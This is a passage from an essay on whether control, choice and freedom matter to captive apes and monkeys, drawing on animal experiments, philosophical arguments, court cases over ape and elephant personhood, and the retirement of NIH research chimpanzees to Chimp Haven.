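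The masters had only slight control. Four times, they sat through 13 minutes of drilling before they could do anything about it. Either a very small amount of control benefits a monkey a lot, or something else helped too. Predictability may have helped, because the lever's appearance reliably signaled to the masters that the noise was about to end, while the yoked monkeys had no such signal. When the experimenters disconnected the lever, they also began presenting it at irregular times, so the masters lost the signal along with the control. The experiment shows that having a working lever made a difference, but it does not fully separate the effect of being able to stop the noise from the effect of knowing when it will stop.

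Control had less consistent effects on the monkeys' social behaviour. About half an hour after the blood test, each monkey spent 30 minutes in a playroom with three others. Three-year-olds that had lost control of the noise were more aggressive than monkeys in any other condition, and monkeys that had never had control made less social contact. These were the only significant effects of control among the 13 kinds of behaviour that Hanson and colleagues analysed.

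Humans respond to noise in much the same way. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, ten volunteers heard 100-decibel noise on two days and could control it on only one of them. On the day without control, they reported more tension, anxiety and helplessness, and their blood contained more of the hormone that prompts the body to release cortisol.

Rats do not fit this pattern. Baratta and colleagues report that electric shocks raise a rat's stress hormones by the same amount and for as long whether or not the rat can end the shocks, even though rats that can end them later behave quite differently from rats that cannot. The shocks may be severe enough to produce a near-maximal response either way, or rats may differ from primates. In either case, a normal cortisol level in a captive ape would be poor evidence that the ape has control over its surroundings.

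### Infants that worked for their food

Most of a zoo ape's day consists of meals, companions and rest rather than loud noise. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, applied the design to pleasant events. They raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four, beginning in the second month of life. Two "master" groups could operate devices to get food, water and treats. Two "yoked" groups had devices that did not work, but whenever a master monkey obtained a reward, its own group and a yoked group both received it at the same time. The fifth group grew up in an ordinary laboratory cage with neither the devices nor the variety of rewards.

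Tests began in the second half of the infants' first year. The masters showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys did, and they explored an unfamiliar playroom more. When the experimenters separated infants from their companions, masters and yoked monkeys reacted alike unless they could do something to cope, in which case the masters seemed to cope better.

On most measures the yoked monkeys were no different from those in the ordinary cage. The extra treats did not make the masters bolder, because the yoked monkeys had the same treats. Treats that came regardless of what an infant did also did not make the yoked monkeys timid, because the monkeys in the ordinary cage were about as timid. The remaining explanation is that the masters benefited from control itself.

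The sample is small, however, because infants that live together affect one another. One nervous infant might unsettle its three companions, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of five groups than of 20 independent monkeys, and only two of the groups had control.

*Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) reports a later experiment of the same kind. For 12 weeks, 12 infant rhesus monkeys received treats, some for pressing a lever and others regardless of what they did. The infants who controlled their treats pressed more, but their baseline cortisol was no different from the others'. Any benefit infants get from controlling treats therefore does not seem to come from lower everyday levels of this stress hormone.

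### Learned helplessness

The yoked design grew out of research on dogs at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that the dogs could end by pressing a panel. Yoked dogs received identical shocks that they could not end, and a third group received none. They later put each dog in a box where it could escape shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to escape just as well as the dogs that had received no shocks, but the yoked dogs failed to learn.

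This passivity was called learned helplessness. According to the original theory, a yoked dog had learned that the shock stopped regardless of what it did, and it expected the same in the new box. This expectation gave it little reason to try and made it harder to learn that it could now end the shock. Seligman and Maier used the theory to predict, correctly, that dogs which had first learned to end shocks would later withstand inescapable ones, an effect they called immunization. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) concluded that uncontrollable events seemed to have motivational, cognitive and emotional effects.

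The passivity also wore off after two or three days, which is hard to explain if it comes from something the animal has learned about the world. The dog experiment could not show whether the master and yoked dogs behaved differently because the yoked dogs had lacked control or because the master dogs had experienced it. Seligman and Maier had assumed that only the lack of control had any effect.

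In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their original theory. Passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged adversity, but an animal can learn that it has control, which prevents the passivity.

Baratta and colleagues describe the mechanism in rats that can stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, and these neurons release serotonin in regions that govern fear and escape. When turning the wheel stops the shock, circuits in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detect this and reduce the neurons' response. The experience also changes how the medial prefrontal cortex responds to later adversity, which would explain immunization.

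The evidence for the brainstem's part in this is strong. When researchers prevent these neurons from becoming active during inescapable shock, the usual changes in behaviour do not follow, and when they activate the neurons with a drug and give no shock, the changes still appear. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025), a review, also associates perceived control with more activity in prefrontal regions and less in the dorsal raphe.

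Under the revised theory, a keeper would have to let an ape experience its efforts working, preferably before something bad happens, whereas under the original theory the keeper would only have to avoid teaching the ape that its efforts are useless. The infant monkeys fit the revised theory better, since those without control over treats turned out much like ordinary laboratory infants, while those with control became bolder. The original theory had predicted that food given regardless of what an animal did would also undermine later learning. Mineka and colleagues did not test exactly that, so their result is only indirect evidence against the prediction.

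Most of the brain research used male rats and repeated electric shocks, conditions very different from life in a decent zoo. Control also doesn't protect against all the effects of shock. Rats that could end the shocks lost as much interest in sugar water and running as rats that could not.

### Choosing for its own sake

Englund and Cronin review several experiments with capuchin monkeys which suggest that expecting to get something better is not the only reason an animal might want a choice.

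In one experiment, capuchins did a set of computer tasks, sometimes in an order they chose and sometimes in one the computer imposed. They performed better when they chose, even when the imposed order matched their known preferences. In another experiment, the monkeys could pick one icon to set the order themselves or another to let the computer set it. They preferred to set it themselves, even when the computer copied the order they had chosen before. In a third experiment, they chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same average reward. Whichever icon a monkey passed over shrank and eventually disappeared unless the monkey chose it again. The monkeys periodically chose the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen.

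These findings fit poorly with the view that options need different consequences to count as genuine choices. In the experiments on task order, the capuchins still wanted to choose even though the consequences were the same either way. This may be because conditions in the wild change, so animals that like keeping their options open tend to do better, and the preference persists even where it gains them nothing. But picking icons on a screen takes little effort, and the experiments do not show how much a monkey would give up in order to choose.

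Research on marmosets, another small monkey, comes closer to daily life in captivity. The marmosets' behaviour improved when they were given extra light and heat, and improved further when they could turn these on and off themselves. Control therefore added to the benefit of the light and heat.

### Apes with an open door

In a study published in 2014, Laura Kurtycz and her colleagues examined how an open door to the outdoors affected apes at Lincoln Park Zoo in Chicago. According to Case Western Reserve University's *How can animals in captivity live better?*, the study ran for two years, and the apes could go out on days between 30 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. They used the outdoor space less than staff had expected. This let the researchers compare only sessions in which the apes stayed indoors, some with the door open and some with it shut, so that grass and sunshine could not explain any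 difference. Judging by the published statistics, the comparison covered six chimpanzees and nine gorillas.

With the door open, the chimpanzees were more social, were inactive less often and directed more behaviour at themselves. The gorillas were inactive more often, handled objects less and fed less.

The results are ambiguous, although Case Western Reserve University describes both species as less anxious with the door open, and Englund and Cronin cite the study as evidence of more positive feelings. On this interpretation, the chimpanzees' greater activity is an improvement, and so is the gorillas' greater inactivity, since it may mean that they were calmer. Both could be true, because the species differ, but the test is not demanding if opposite results both count as improvements. The increase in self-directed behaviour is also hard to call a sign of calm, because such behaviour can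 include scratching, which increases in chimpanzees after a fight.

Opening the door may have affected the apes in ways other than giving them a choice. If some went out, those that stayed in had more room and fewer companions, which could by itself alter how much they groomed or moved about. The study also tested access rather than control, because staff decided when the door was open. The study is reasonable evidence that an open door affects apes that stay inside, but weak evidence that it makes them happier.

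Apes can spend much of their time in a small part of the space open to them. *Space use selectivity by chimpanzees and gorillas in an indoor/outdoor enclosure* draws on four years of records for 23 apes. The chimpanzees spent half their time in 3.2% of the available space, and the gorillas spent half of theirs in 1.5%. A zoo short of money might take these figures as a reason to close the areas the apes used less.

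The time an animal spends somewhere is a poor measure of how much it values being there. In experiments with American mink, also covered in Englund and Cronin's review, the animals spent 300% more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths. Yet they worked much harder to reach the baths, and their cortisol rose only when they were kept from them. Making an ape work for access, for example by pushing an increasingly heavy door, would reveal more about what it values than counting its visits.

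Polar bears in a zoo played together more and showed less repetitive behaviour when they could get into private dens, although they spent only 2% more of the time there. Englund and Cronin infer that the bears benefited from having the choice rather than from the dens. This is plausible, but bears would also use the dens rarely if they went there only when another bear threatened them. In that case they would need the dens themselves, not just the choice.

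### Refusing, and who sets the options

An ape can also exercise control by refusing to do something. *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes*, published in January 2026, counts a chimpanzee's decision not to take part in training as a form of control. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* applies the same idea to medical care, where an animal should be able to stop cooperating at any time.

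A refusal is effective if it changes what happens to the animal. If a chimpanzee turns away from a syringe and staff wait until the following week to try again, her refusal has done this, at least for a while. If they fire a dart at her that afternoon, it has changed only the method. Using the dart can be justified, since an infection may need treatment sooner, but the training session then offered her less control than it seemed to.

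Zoos now routinely speak of giving animals choice and control, but Rust, Clegg and Fernandez (2024), in *The voice of choice*, found that researchers have done little to evaluate the idea quantitatively. Researchers still don't know, for example, how many options are enough. Englund and Cronin point out that economic theory would suggest each additional option is worth less than the last, and that too many options can lead humans to choose badly. They consider it unclear whether either holds for other animals.

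Taking options away may do more harm than never providing them. The three-year-old monkeys that lost control over the noise became more aggressive than those that had never had control. Similarly, Špinka warns that an animal that grows up in stimulating surroundings and then moves to a barren enclosure may be less prepared for it than an animal that has known nothing else, because the skills it has developed are of little use there. He thinks this needs more research.

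In all these cases the keeper decides which options to offer. *Welfare Through Competence*, a 2022 framework for designing technology for animals, recommends offering only choices that are helpful and not harmful. This is sensible for food, because many zoo apes are already overweight and full control over what they eat would probably shorten some of their lives. The biologist Marian Dawkins proposed keeping animals healthy and giving them what they want, but a keeper may not be able to do both with food.

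The same power extends to decisions that don't affect the ape's health. A zoo may give its apes a button, a heater and a second yard that they understand and can use, but it can still decide which apes to move to another zoo. The monkeys in the noise experiment could stop the drilling, but they could not let themselves out of the soundproof room.

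## Whether apes have an interest in freedom itself

A good zoo can give its apes some control over food, light and company, and this probably improves their lives. Suppose a zoo has done all it can for a chimpanzee. She is healthy, gets on with her companions and can change most of what she dislikes about her day, but she cannot leave. Does keeping her there still wrong her?

Whether apes have an interest in freedom itself depends partly on how freedom is good for an animal. Freedom has instrumental value if it helps the animal get something else, such as food it likes or distance from a bully. It has intrinsic value if the animal's life goes better simply because it is free. If freedom has only instrumental value, an animal is no worse off without it when a keeper supplies everything that freedom would have brought.

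### Cochrane's argument

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that freedom has only instrumental value for most animals. Some campaigners compare keeping animals to slavery, which kinder slave owners could not have put right. Cochrane rejects the comparison for most species. His argument runs as follows:

1. Something is in an individual's interest only if it makes life go better for that individual.
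2. Freedom does this in itself only for an autonomous being, meaning one that can frame, revise and pursue its own conception of a good life.
3. Most animals cannot do this.
4. Freedom is therefore in most animals' interest only when it brings them something else that is good for them, such as pleasure or relief from suffering.

Cochrane begins by distinguishing a life that is good for an animal from one that is typical of its species. The philosophers Paul Taylor and Martha Nussbaum hold that animals benefit from living as their species naturally lives. Cochrane replies that a stag that fights his rivals may be a better specimen, but if he loses and is seriously injured, his life has not gone better for him.

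Cochrane uses human examples to connect freedom with autonomy. Truman Burbank, the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, enjoys his life and doesn't know that it is a television programme in which his wife and friends are actors. Cochrane also imagines a woman raised as a slave who wants above all to serve her master. Most people still think that both would be better off free. Cochrane's explanation is that other people have decided what kind of life Truman and the slave can pursue. A horse bred and trained for show jumping is in a different position, because it could never have planned another life. Cochrane sees no harm in the training if it is kind.

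He thinks fish, frogs, rats and cats have desires but give little sign of reflecting on them. He is much less sure about great apes. Some have learned to communicate with signs, and there are anecdotes of gorillas expressing regret, which seems to require judging one's own past behaviour. But an ape could sign that it wants something without thinking about whether to want it, and some experiments suggest that even great apes cannot hold back and modify their immediate desires.

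Cochrane is unsure whether great apes are autonomous. Because keeping them may be harmful in itself, he recommends that states ban it as a precaution. His argument therefore allows people to keep many other animals but doesn't support keeping apes in zoos, however good their care.

Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities may also be unable to frame a conception of a good life, in which case Cochrane's account implies that they have no intrinsic interest in freedom either. Cochrane accepts this. He points out that adults already interfere with infants constantly for the infants' own good, and that both groups still have strong interests in avoiding suffering and staying alive. Those interests rule out cruelty and slavery, but someone who thinks that even harmless confinement would wrong such a person has a reason to reject his account.

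### Self-direction and dignity

The philosopher Lori Gruen replies to Cochrane in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011). She grants that perhaps no other animal has a conception of the good life, but thinks autonomy can also mean acting on one's own wants rather than wants imposed from outside. Many animals are autonomous in this sense. They save tools or food for later, make and break alliances, and differ from other members of their group in what they eat and whom they spend time with. Gruen concludes that their freedom to act as they choose, within the range of behaviour typical of their species, is valuable in itself.

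In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), Valéry Giroux rejects Cochrane's focus on positive liberty, or governing one's own life. Freedom can instead mean that nobody interferes with an individual, or that nobody has the power to interfere at will. Giroux argues that any being capable of agency has an interest in these kinds of freedom, and that a right to be free should protect that interest.

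Cochrane had already answered a similar proposal from Tom Regan, who calls an animal autonomous if it has preferences and can act to satisfy them. Cochrane argued that a pet dog with a loving owner can pursue food, comfort, company and exercise without being free, whereas a slave with a kind master cannot choose her own life. This answer works better for the dog than for a chimpanzee, because in most enclosures a chimpanzee that wants to avoid a companion for a week, or to leave her group for another, cannot do so.

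But Cochrane could reply that concern for welfare already covers the chimpanzee's frustrated wishes. To show that freedom has value beyond this, Gruen needs her further claim that it is good for an animal to satisfy its interests by its own efforts. The capuchins give this claim some support, since they liked to choose even when choosing gained them nothing. But they were captive and made their choices on a screen, so the experiment shows at most that they care about choosing. It doesn't show that they care about leaving captivity.

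Gruen also argues that captivity can violate an animal's dignity without making it suffer. One of her examples is a bear in the Moscow Circus that wore a frilly apron and walked on its hind legs behind a toy pram. She thinks people deny animals dignity when they make them look ridiculous, suppress behaviour humans find distasteful or prevent them from controlling their own lives. Nussbaum bases dignity on the capacities typical of a species, but Gruen has doubts about natural functions and emphasises respect for the animal's life as its own.

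In a published comment on the essay, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius offers another explanation of why dressing up bears is wrong. Treating animals as amusements may encourage people to harm them in other ways, which would be a reason to stop even if bears have no dignity. She also notes that some dogs seem to enjoy learning silly tricks. Her explanation covers what is wrong with the circus quite well, but it gives less reason to object to a respectful zoo that never makes its apes perform. If such a zoo still violates its apes' dignity, it must be because it controls their lives, which again raises the question of whether self-direction has value in itself.

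### Freedom as a safeguard against a keeper's mistakes

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, avoids this question. He argues that even if freedom may be only a means to other goods, a keeper cannot just supply those goods directly and ignore freedom. Freedom can have what he calls non-specific value, which does not reduce to the benefits of particular options that someone can list in advance.

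He gives three reasons for this: an animal's wants change as it ages, keepers often don't know what it wants and cannot ask it, and it may become helpless if it has no control over sources of stress. Schmidt adds that animals may find restrictions harder to bear than humans do, because a human patient can understand the purpose of an unpleasant procedure but an animal usually cannot.

These reasons matter most when people make rules for many animals over many years. One cat may be content living its whole life indoors, but that does not justify keeping every cat inside. Schmidt's example of a better arrangement is Tommy, a dog on Schmidt's old street in Santiago. A family fed Tommy, and he usually slept at their house, but he chose when to stay. He spent his days barking at cars, visiting neighbours and meeting other dogs.

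Schmidt argues for a presumption in favour of freedom that other goods can outweigh, and not all three of his reasons support letting an animal leave. The evidence on helplessness mainly supports giving the animal control over stress, which a keeper can often do inside an enclosure. The argument from ignorance supports giving it more options, but this argument weakens as the keeper learns more, and would have little force if the keeper could predict everything an ape would ever want. Much of Schmidt's case might likewise not apply to an AI that understood humans far better than zookeepers understand apes.

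### Whether captivity itself lowers welfare

Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, think that philosophers have relied too much on intuition on this question and that researchers should measure how captive and wild animals fare. They define welfare as how an animal's life feels to it, and they treat freedom as a matter of degree. Wild animals stay out of territories that their neighbours defend, follow the same tracks between food and water, and lose meals and mates to stronger rivals. Captive animals usually have fewer options but face less hunger, disease and danger.

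On this view, captivity need not lower welfare, and some captive environments may be better than many wild ones. Browning and Veit are less confident about great apes, elephants and whales, because zoos may not be able to meet the needs of animals with such complex minds and social lives. If so, the harm would probably come from what the zoo fails to provide, such as space or mental challenge, rather than from captivity itself.

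They also say that freedom could be intrinsically good for animals that enjoy exercising it. As evidence, they cite monkeys that were given a light switch and turned the light up when it was low and down when it was high. This may show that the monkeys liked making the change, but monkeys that preferred medium light would have done the same. Cochrane would call this value instrumental, since the freedom is good only because of the pleasure it brings. The distinction matters in practice because a zoo can provide this pleasure by installing a switch.

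To separate freedom from its benefits, Browning and Veit propose comparing wild and captive animals that have the same resources and opportunities. If the wild animals fared better, freedom itself would probably be part of the reason. They also suggest tracking captive animals before and after release. Such comparisons would be very hard to make, since a forest with the same food, safety and medical care as a zoo would hardly be wild. Researchers have also done almost no work on methods for making them.

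The comparison would also not settle the whole dispute, because Truman Burbank would score very well on any measure of how life feels. Browning and Veit acknowledge that freedom may be valuable for reasons other than welfare, and they doubt that stories like his show that even human welfare requires autonomy. If they are right, people who think Truman has lost something important must explain the loss by something other than his welfare.

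### An ape that stays when the door opens

A harder case is a zoo-born chimpanzee who is healthy, has settled companions and shows no abnormal behaviour. When her keepers open a door to a protected forest, she stays where she is.

Veterinary Practice, a trade magazine, describes an open-door test of captive conditions, which it credits to Peng and Broom. If an animal leaves and then returns, its conditions may be good, and if it doesn't return, they may be poor. The magazine notes that the animal may also come back only for food. An ape that never goes out is even harder to interpret. She may like her home, fear unfamiliar ground, want to stay with her companions, or not know that there is a forest outside.

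Her keepers could learn more by leaving the door open for months, putting food on both sides and letting her explore with her companions. If she explored and still came home every night, that would be good evidence that she prefers her enclosure, and Browning and Veit would have little reason to think that living there harms her welfare.

Cochrane's view of a chimpanzee who stays when the door is open depends on whether she is autonomous. If she isn't, keeping her does her no harm. If she is, her decision to stay might count as choosing her own life, since he allows that autonomous people can choose to live with interference. But the slave who wants only to serve her master would also stay. Gruen points out that captives can adapt their desires to their conditions. A chimpanzee who grew up in a zoo may have done this, so her staying doesn't show what she would have wanted if she had grown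 up somewhere else.

Schmidt's argument has the clearest practical implication, which is that keepers should leave the door open if the forest is reasonably safe. The chimpanzee prefers the enclosure today, but she may want to leave when a friend dies or a new male joins the group, so her current preference is no reason to lock her in. As long as the door stays open, she lives rather like Tommy.

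Keepers who leave an ape's door open could still shut it. On Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, that power is domination and leaves her unfree. Giroux thinks that animals can have an interest in being free from such domination, while Schmidt doubts that they have reason to care about a power that nobody uses. Schmidt's doubt seems reasonable for an ape that doesn't know her keepers have the power. If she loses anything by it, the loss is not one she could notice, and it doesn't remove any option she now has.

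The case against the keepers is stronger if they lock the door. They would be assuming that the chimpanzee's wants will not change and that she cannot reflect on how she wants to live, and nobody yet knows enough about chimpanzees to be confident of either assumption.

### Apes and elephants in court

Courts have mostly dealt with the narrower question of whether an ape counts as a person. In a habeas corpus case, a court requires whoever is holding a person to justify the detention, so a judge must settle that question before considering whether an ape's confinement is wrong. Most American cases have failed at that stage.

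In 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that campaigns for animals' legal rights, filed cases in New York for the chimpanzees Tommy, Kiko, Hercules and Leo. An appeals court ruled against Tommy in 2014, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The following year, a judge ordered Stony Brook University to justify holding Hercules and Leo for research, but then ruled that the decision in Tommy's case bound her. New York's highest court declined to hear further appeals for Tommy and Kiko in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that outcome but wrote that a chimpanzee is certainly not merely a thing.

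The organisation got further with Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The same high court agreed to hear her case but ruled against her in 2022 by five votes to two, as Hegyi reports in *Et Tu, Brute?*, a New Hampshire Public Radio podcast. Happy died in May 2026.

In 2016, an Argentine judge, María Alejandra Mauricio, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone at Mendoza's zoo after her companions had died. Mauricio recognised Cecilia as a nonhuman subject of rights and ordered the zoo to send her to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the next year.

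American courts have not followed this example. In Michigan, the Nonhuman Rights Project tried to move a group of chimpanzees from the DeYoung Family Zoo to a nature preserve. The zoo replied that animals are property and that an exception for intelligent animals would have no stopping point, according to WVPE's *UP zoo says MI Supreme Court should say no to human rights* (2026). It also argued that the move would not be in the chimpanzees' interests, because they had never lived in the wild. That would be a strong objection to leaving them to feed themselves in a forest, but it is a weaker objection to moving them to a preserve where people would still care for them.

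The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in July 2026, leaving the lower court's decision against the chimpanzees in place. WKAR's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) reports that Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She thought the lower court had misapplied social contract theory and that the case raised "profound questions about bodily autonomy". The organisation said it would probably ask the court to reconsider, although such requests rarely succeed.

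Other cases continue, mainly for elephants. A Pennsylvania judge has ordered the Pittsburgh Zoo to answer a petition for five of them. The animal rights group behind the petition counts this as only the third habeas corpus order for nonhuman animals in American history, according to WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group's lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo*. The order requires the zoo to defend the confinement but does not end it. The Hawaii Supreme Court has scheduled a hearing for 9 November 2026 on Mari and Vaigai, two elephants that have lived together at the Honolulu Zoo for 34 years. If they win, they will move to a large sanctuary, according to WTOP News' *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (2026).

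Lawyers in these cases speak of liberty, but they usually ask for a transfer. In 2015, a New York appeals court held that habeas corpus would not help Kiko even if he were a person, because the Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move him to another facility rather than release him. A transfer makes sense for an animal that could not survive alone, and a sanctuary may offer much more space and better company. Cecilia's victory took her out of a zoo where she had no companions, but people in Brazil still decided where she could go.

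## The retirement of laboratory chimpanzees

Cecilia moved to her sanctuary because a judge recognised her as a subject of rights. Hundreds of American laboratory chimpanzees have moved to sanctuaries under a law that gives them no rights but requires the federal government to care for them once researchers no longer need them.

### How invasive research ended in the United States

Congress passed the Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance and Protection (CHIMP) Act in 2000. It set up a sanctuary system for chimpanzees that federal agencies had used, bred or bought for research. Most of these chimpanzees belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, or depended on its funding.

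The act did not stop experiments. In the same year, NIH took custody of 288 chimpanzees from the Coulston Foundation, which had repeatedly violated animal welfare law. The animals stayed on Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, at what became the Alamogordo Primate Facility. According to 2nd Life Media Alamogordo, the Air Force insisted that no more research take place there, but NIH could still use them elsewhere. In 2010, NIH announced that 186 of them would go back to laboratories by the end of 2011, after ten years without experiments, as Ledford reports in *Chimps' fate ignites debate*.

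According to *Biomedical Research Using Chimps Curtailed* (Greenfieldboyce, 2011), the plan caused a controversy that led to a review of the whole field. The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, concluded in 2011 that research on chimpanzees had become "largely unnecessary". Its committee set three conditions for any remaining biomedical study: the knowledge had to be necessary for public health, it had to be unobtainable from another model or from ethical research on humans, and the chimpanzees had to live in suitable physical and social surroundings. The committee split evenly on whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine met these conditions.

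For behavioural studies, the committee also required that the animals acquiesce in the procedures. A chimpanzee could therefore end a memory test by walking away, but the conditions for biomedical research gave her no way to refuse being infected or biopsied.

NIH accepted the criteria and, in June 2013, decided to phase out most of its research on chimpanzees but keep 50 animals in reserve. Two years later, the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, as wild ones already were, so researchers now needed a permit for anything that could harm them. In November 2015, NIH (2015) gave up the reserve and made all the chimpanzees it owned eligible for retirement. Francis Collins, then its director, said that NIH had approved no new biomedical projects on chimpanzees since 2013 and that demand had fallen sharply. He added that NIH would keep supporting research on other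 primates.

Collins had also said that using chimpanzees required a stronger justification because of their likeness to humans. Both reasons probably mattered, but the order of events suggests that falling demand made the decision much easier. NIH retired its last research chimpanzees fifteen years after the CHIMP Act, when hardly anyone was asking to use them.

### What remains legal

The European Union banned the use of great apes in experiments in 2010. A member state can provisionally allow an exception if the research is essential to preserve the species, or if an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating disease threatens humans. The law covers only procedures that could cause at least as much pain or distress as a skillfully given injection, so researchers may still watch apes in a zoo or give them puzzles to solve.

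The United States has no statute that forbids experiments on chimpanzees. VICE's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (2026) describes the American rules as matching bans in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and in practice the result is similar. But NIH's decision binds only research that NIH supports, and a later director could change it. A private company could apply for a permit, although the Fish and Wildlife Service said it would grant one only for work that benefits the species. As of November 2015, NIH knew of no applications.

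Some chimpanzees also remain in research institutions but are not used in research. In January 2022, the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia had 30 that did not belong to NIH. They lived in social groups and were not in any studies, according to Michigan Public's *The NIH is 'largely finished' moving its former research chimps*. The CHIMP Act does not require their owner to send them to a sanctuary.

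### Chimp Haven

The federal sanctuary is Chimp Haven, which a charity runs on 200 acres near Keithville, Louisiana. Its first two chimpanzees arrived in 2005. By January 2022 it had 330, and more than 50 staff looked after them. The sanctuary had wooded areas surrounded by moats. The average group had 11 members, compared with 20 to more than 100 in the wild.

Research facilities generally keep chimpanzees in smaller groups than Chimp Haven does, but not always in bare cages. At Alamogordo, the chimpanzees had domed climbing structures and access to the outdoors, and some had known the same carers for decades. Moving to Chimp Haven usually gives a chimpanzee more companions and more space, but takes it away from people and surroundings it knows well.

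Sanctuary care also costs the government less. Michigan Public reports that NIH paid about $26 a day for each chimpanzee at the Chimp Haven sanctuary, compared with about $97 or $124 at a research facility. These figures exaggerate the saving, because Chimp Haven has to raise part of its own budget and the animals still in laboratories were mostly ill. But the gap is large enough that the dispute over the frailest chimpanzees is hard to explain as an attempt by NIH to save money.

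### Too frail to move

In 2016, NIH planned to move about 360 chimpanzees to Chimp Haven by the autumn of 2026, or by 2023 if the sanctuary could expand quickly enough (Mcconnaughey 2016, *NIH*). However, many of them were old and had heart disease or diabetes.

An NIH working group recommended in 2018 that all chimpanzees be moved to a sanctuary unless the move was "extremely likely to shorten their lives". The director of the Yerkes centre objected that nobody could say what "extremely likely" meant, according to *How to Decide Whether Ailing Chimps Get Moved to a Sanctuary* in The New York Times. More than 4,000 people commented on the proposals, and NIH replaced the phrase so that a chimpanzee would stay only if moving it would "severely and irreversibly accelerate deterioration" of its physical and behavioural health.

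To apply this rule, veterinarians adapted a five-class scale that anaesthetists use to judge whether a patient is fit for surgery. NIH recommended moving chimpanzees in the first three classes, left the fourth to case-by-case decisions, and did not move those in the fifth, which were close to death. A veterinarian at the sending facility assigned each chimpanzee's class and had to sign a health certificate before the animal could travel.

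In October 2019, NIH (2019) announced that the last 44 chimpanzees at Alamogordo would stay there for the rest of their lives. A panel of NIH veterinarians who did not work for the facilities or the sanctuary had judged that moving them would seriously endanger their health. NIH cited diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease, arthritis, an amputated leg and, for some, close bonds with others in the group.

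The Humane Society of the United States and other groups sued NIH, and in December 2022 Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby ruled that the agency had broken the law. The CHIMP Act states that all surplus chimpanzees the government owns "shall be accepted into the sanctuary system". NIH argued that this only required the sanctuary to take the animals NIH offered. Because the act uses "may" for chimpanzees with other owners, Griggsby took "shall" to mean that NIH had no discretion over its own. She also noted that Congress had expected old and sick animals to enter the system. In *Humane Society of the United States v. National Institutes of Health* (2022), reprinted by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, she calls NIH's concern for the frailest animals understandable but refers the agency to Congress for any exception.

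In Animal Protection New Mexico's *A major victory for the Alamogordo chimps!*, the plaintiffs celebrated the ruling on behalf of thirty survivors, but the chimpanzees stayed where they were. The judge had observed in a footnote that both sides seemed to agree that NIH need not transfer a "moribund" chimpanzee. NIH dropped its appeal in March 2024, as the plaintiffs announced in Humane World Action Fund's *NIH abandons appeal of federal judge's ruling* (2024). It then relied on the footnote, classing as moribund all 28 chimpanzees that had been at Alamogordo the previous October. NIH defined "moribund" as having a disease that "could result in abrupt death".

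Felicia Nutter, a wildlife veterinarian at Tufts University, replied that the word normally means death is imminent and cannot properly describe an animal for three years. Another veterinarian, Kathryn Gamble, accepted that transport was risky but said even serious heart disease did not rule it out. Neither had examined the chimpanzees, according to Talk With Rattan's *Fate of Retired Research Chimps Still in Limbo* (2024). At least 21 of the 28 were alive in Louisiana about a year and a half after the count, which supports Nutter's view.

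In November 2024, NIH agreed to move the chimpanzees out of Alamogordo. The contractor there had warned that many of the staff would retire by July 2025, and NIH said that it was hard to recruit replacements for specialised work in such a remote place. *Retired research chimps to be moved from New Mexico* (Montoya Bryan, 2024) reports the Humane Society's argument that its lawsuit and its supporters' letters had played a major role. The ruling probably made it harder for NIH to find another way to keep the animals there. But NIH had resisted moving them for almost two years after the ruling, and it agreed when many of the carers were about to retire.

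### What happened to the 44

No single record follows all 44 chimpanzees, but counts from different years show how the group shrank.

| Date | Chimpanzees at Alamogordo | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 44 | NIH |
| January 2022 | 35 | Michigan Public |
| December 2022 | 30 | Animal Protection New Mexico |
| October 2023 | 28 | Talk With Rattan |
| March 2024 | 26 | Humane World Action Fund |
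| November 2024 | 23 | Montoya Bryan |

The group shrank by 21 chimpanzees in five years, and all of them almost certainly died, since NIH was not moving any. By April 2025, 21 of the other 23 had reached Chimp Haven in four transports. Another, Patricia, died during the transfer, according to KIOS's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven*. The remaining chimpanzee may have died before it could be moved.

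Rana Smith, who runs Chimp Haven, said that the anaesthetic had probably killed Patricia. The other chimpanzees went into their crates without anaesthetic and had no further trouble. If Smith is right, much of the danger came from anaesthesia, which staff could avoid.

After these transfers, NIH reconsidered the chimpanzees it still had at the Keeling Center in Bastrop, Texas. On 18 November 2026, it announced that these chimpanzees, its last waiting to move, would also go to Chimp Haven. The transfers should begin in early 2027, according to FOX 7 Austin's *NIH-owned chimpanzees at Texas facility to be relocated to Louisiana federal sanctuary* (2026). VICE reported a week later that they would continue group by group through the year. NIH will therefore miss its 2016 deadline. The American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Last of NIH chimps headed for sanctuary* (2026) and VICE both give the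 number of chimpanzees as 33, while Lwiro Primate Fund's *Last Federal Research Chimpanzees Headed to Sanctuary* gives 34.

### Weighing the journey against the life after it

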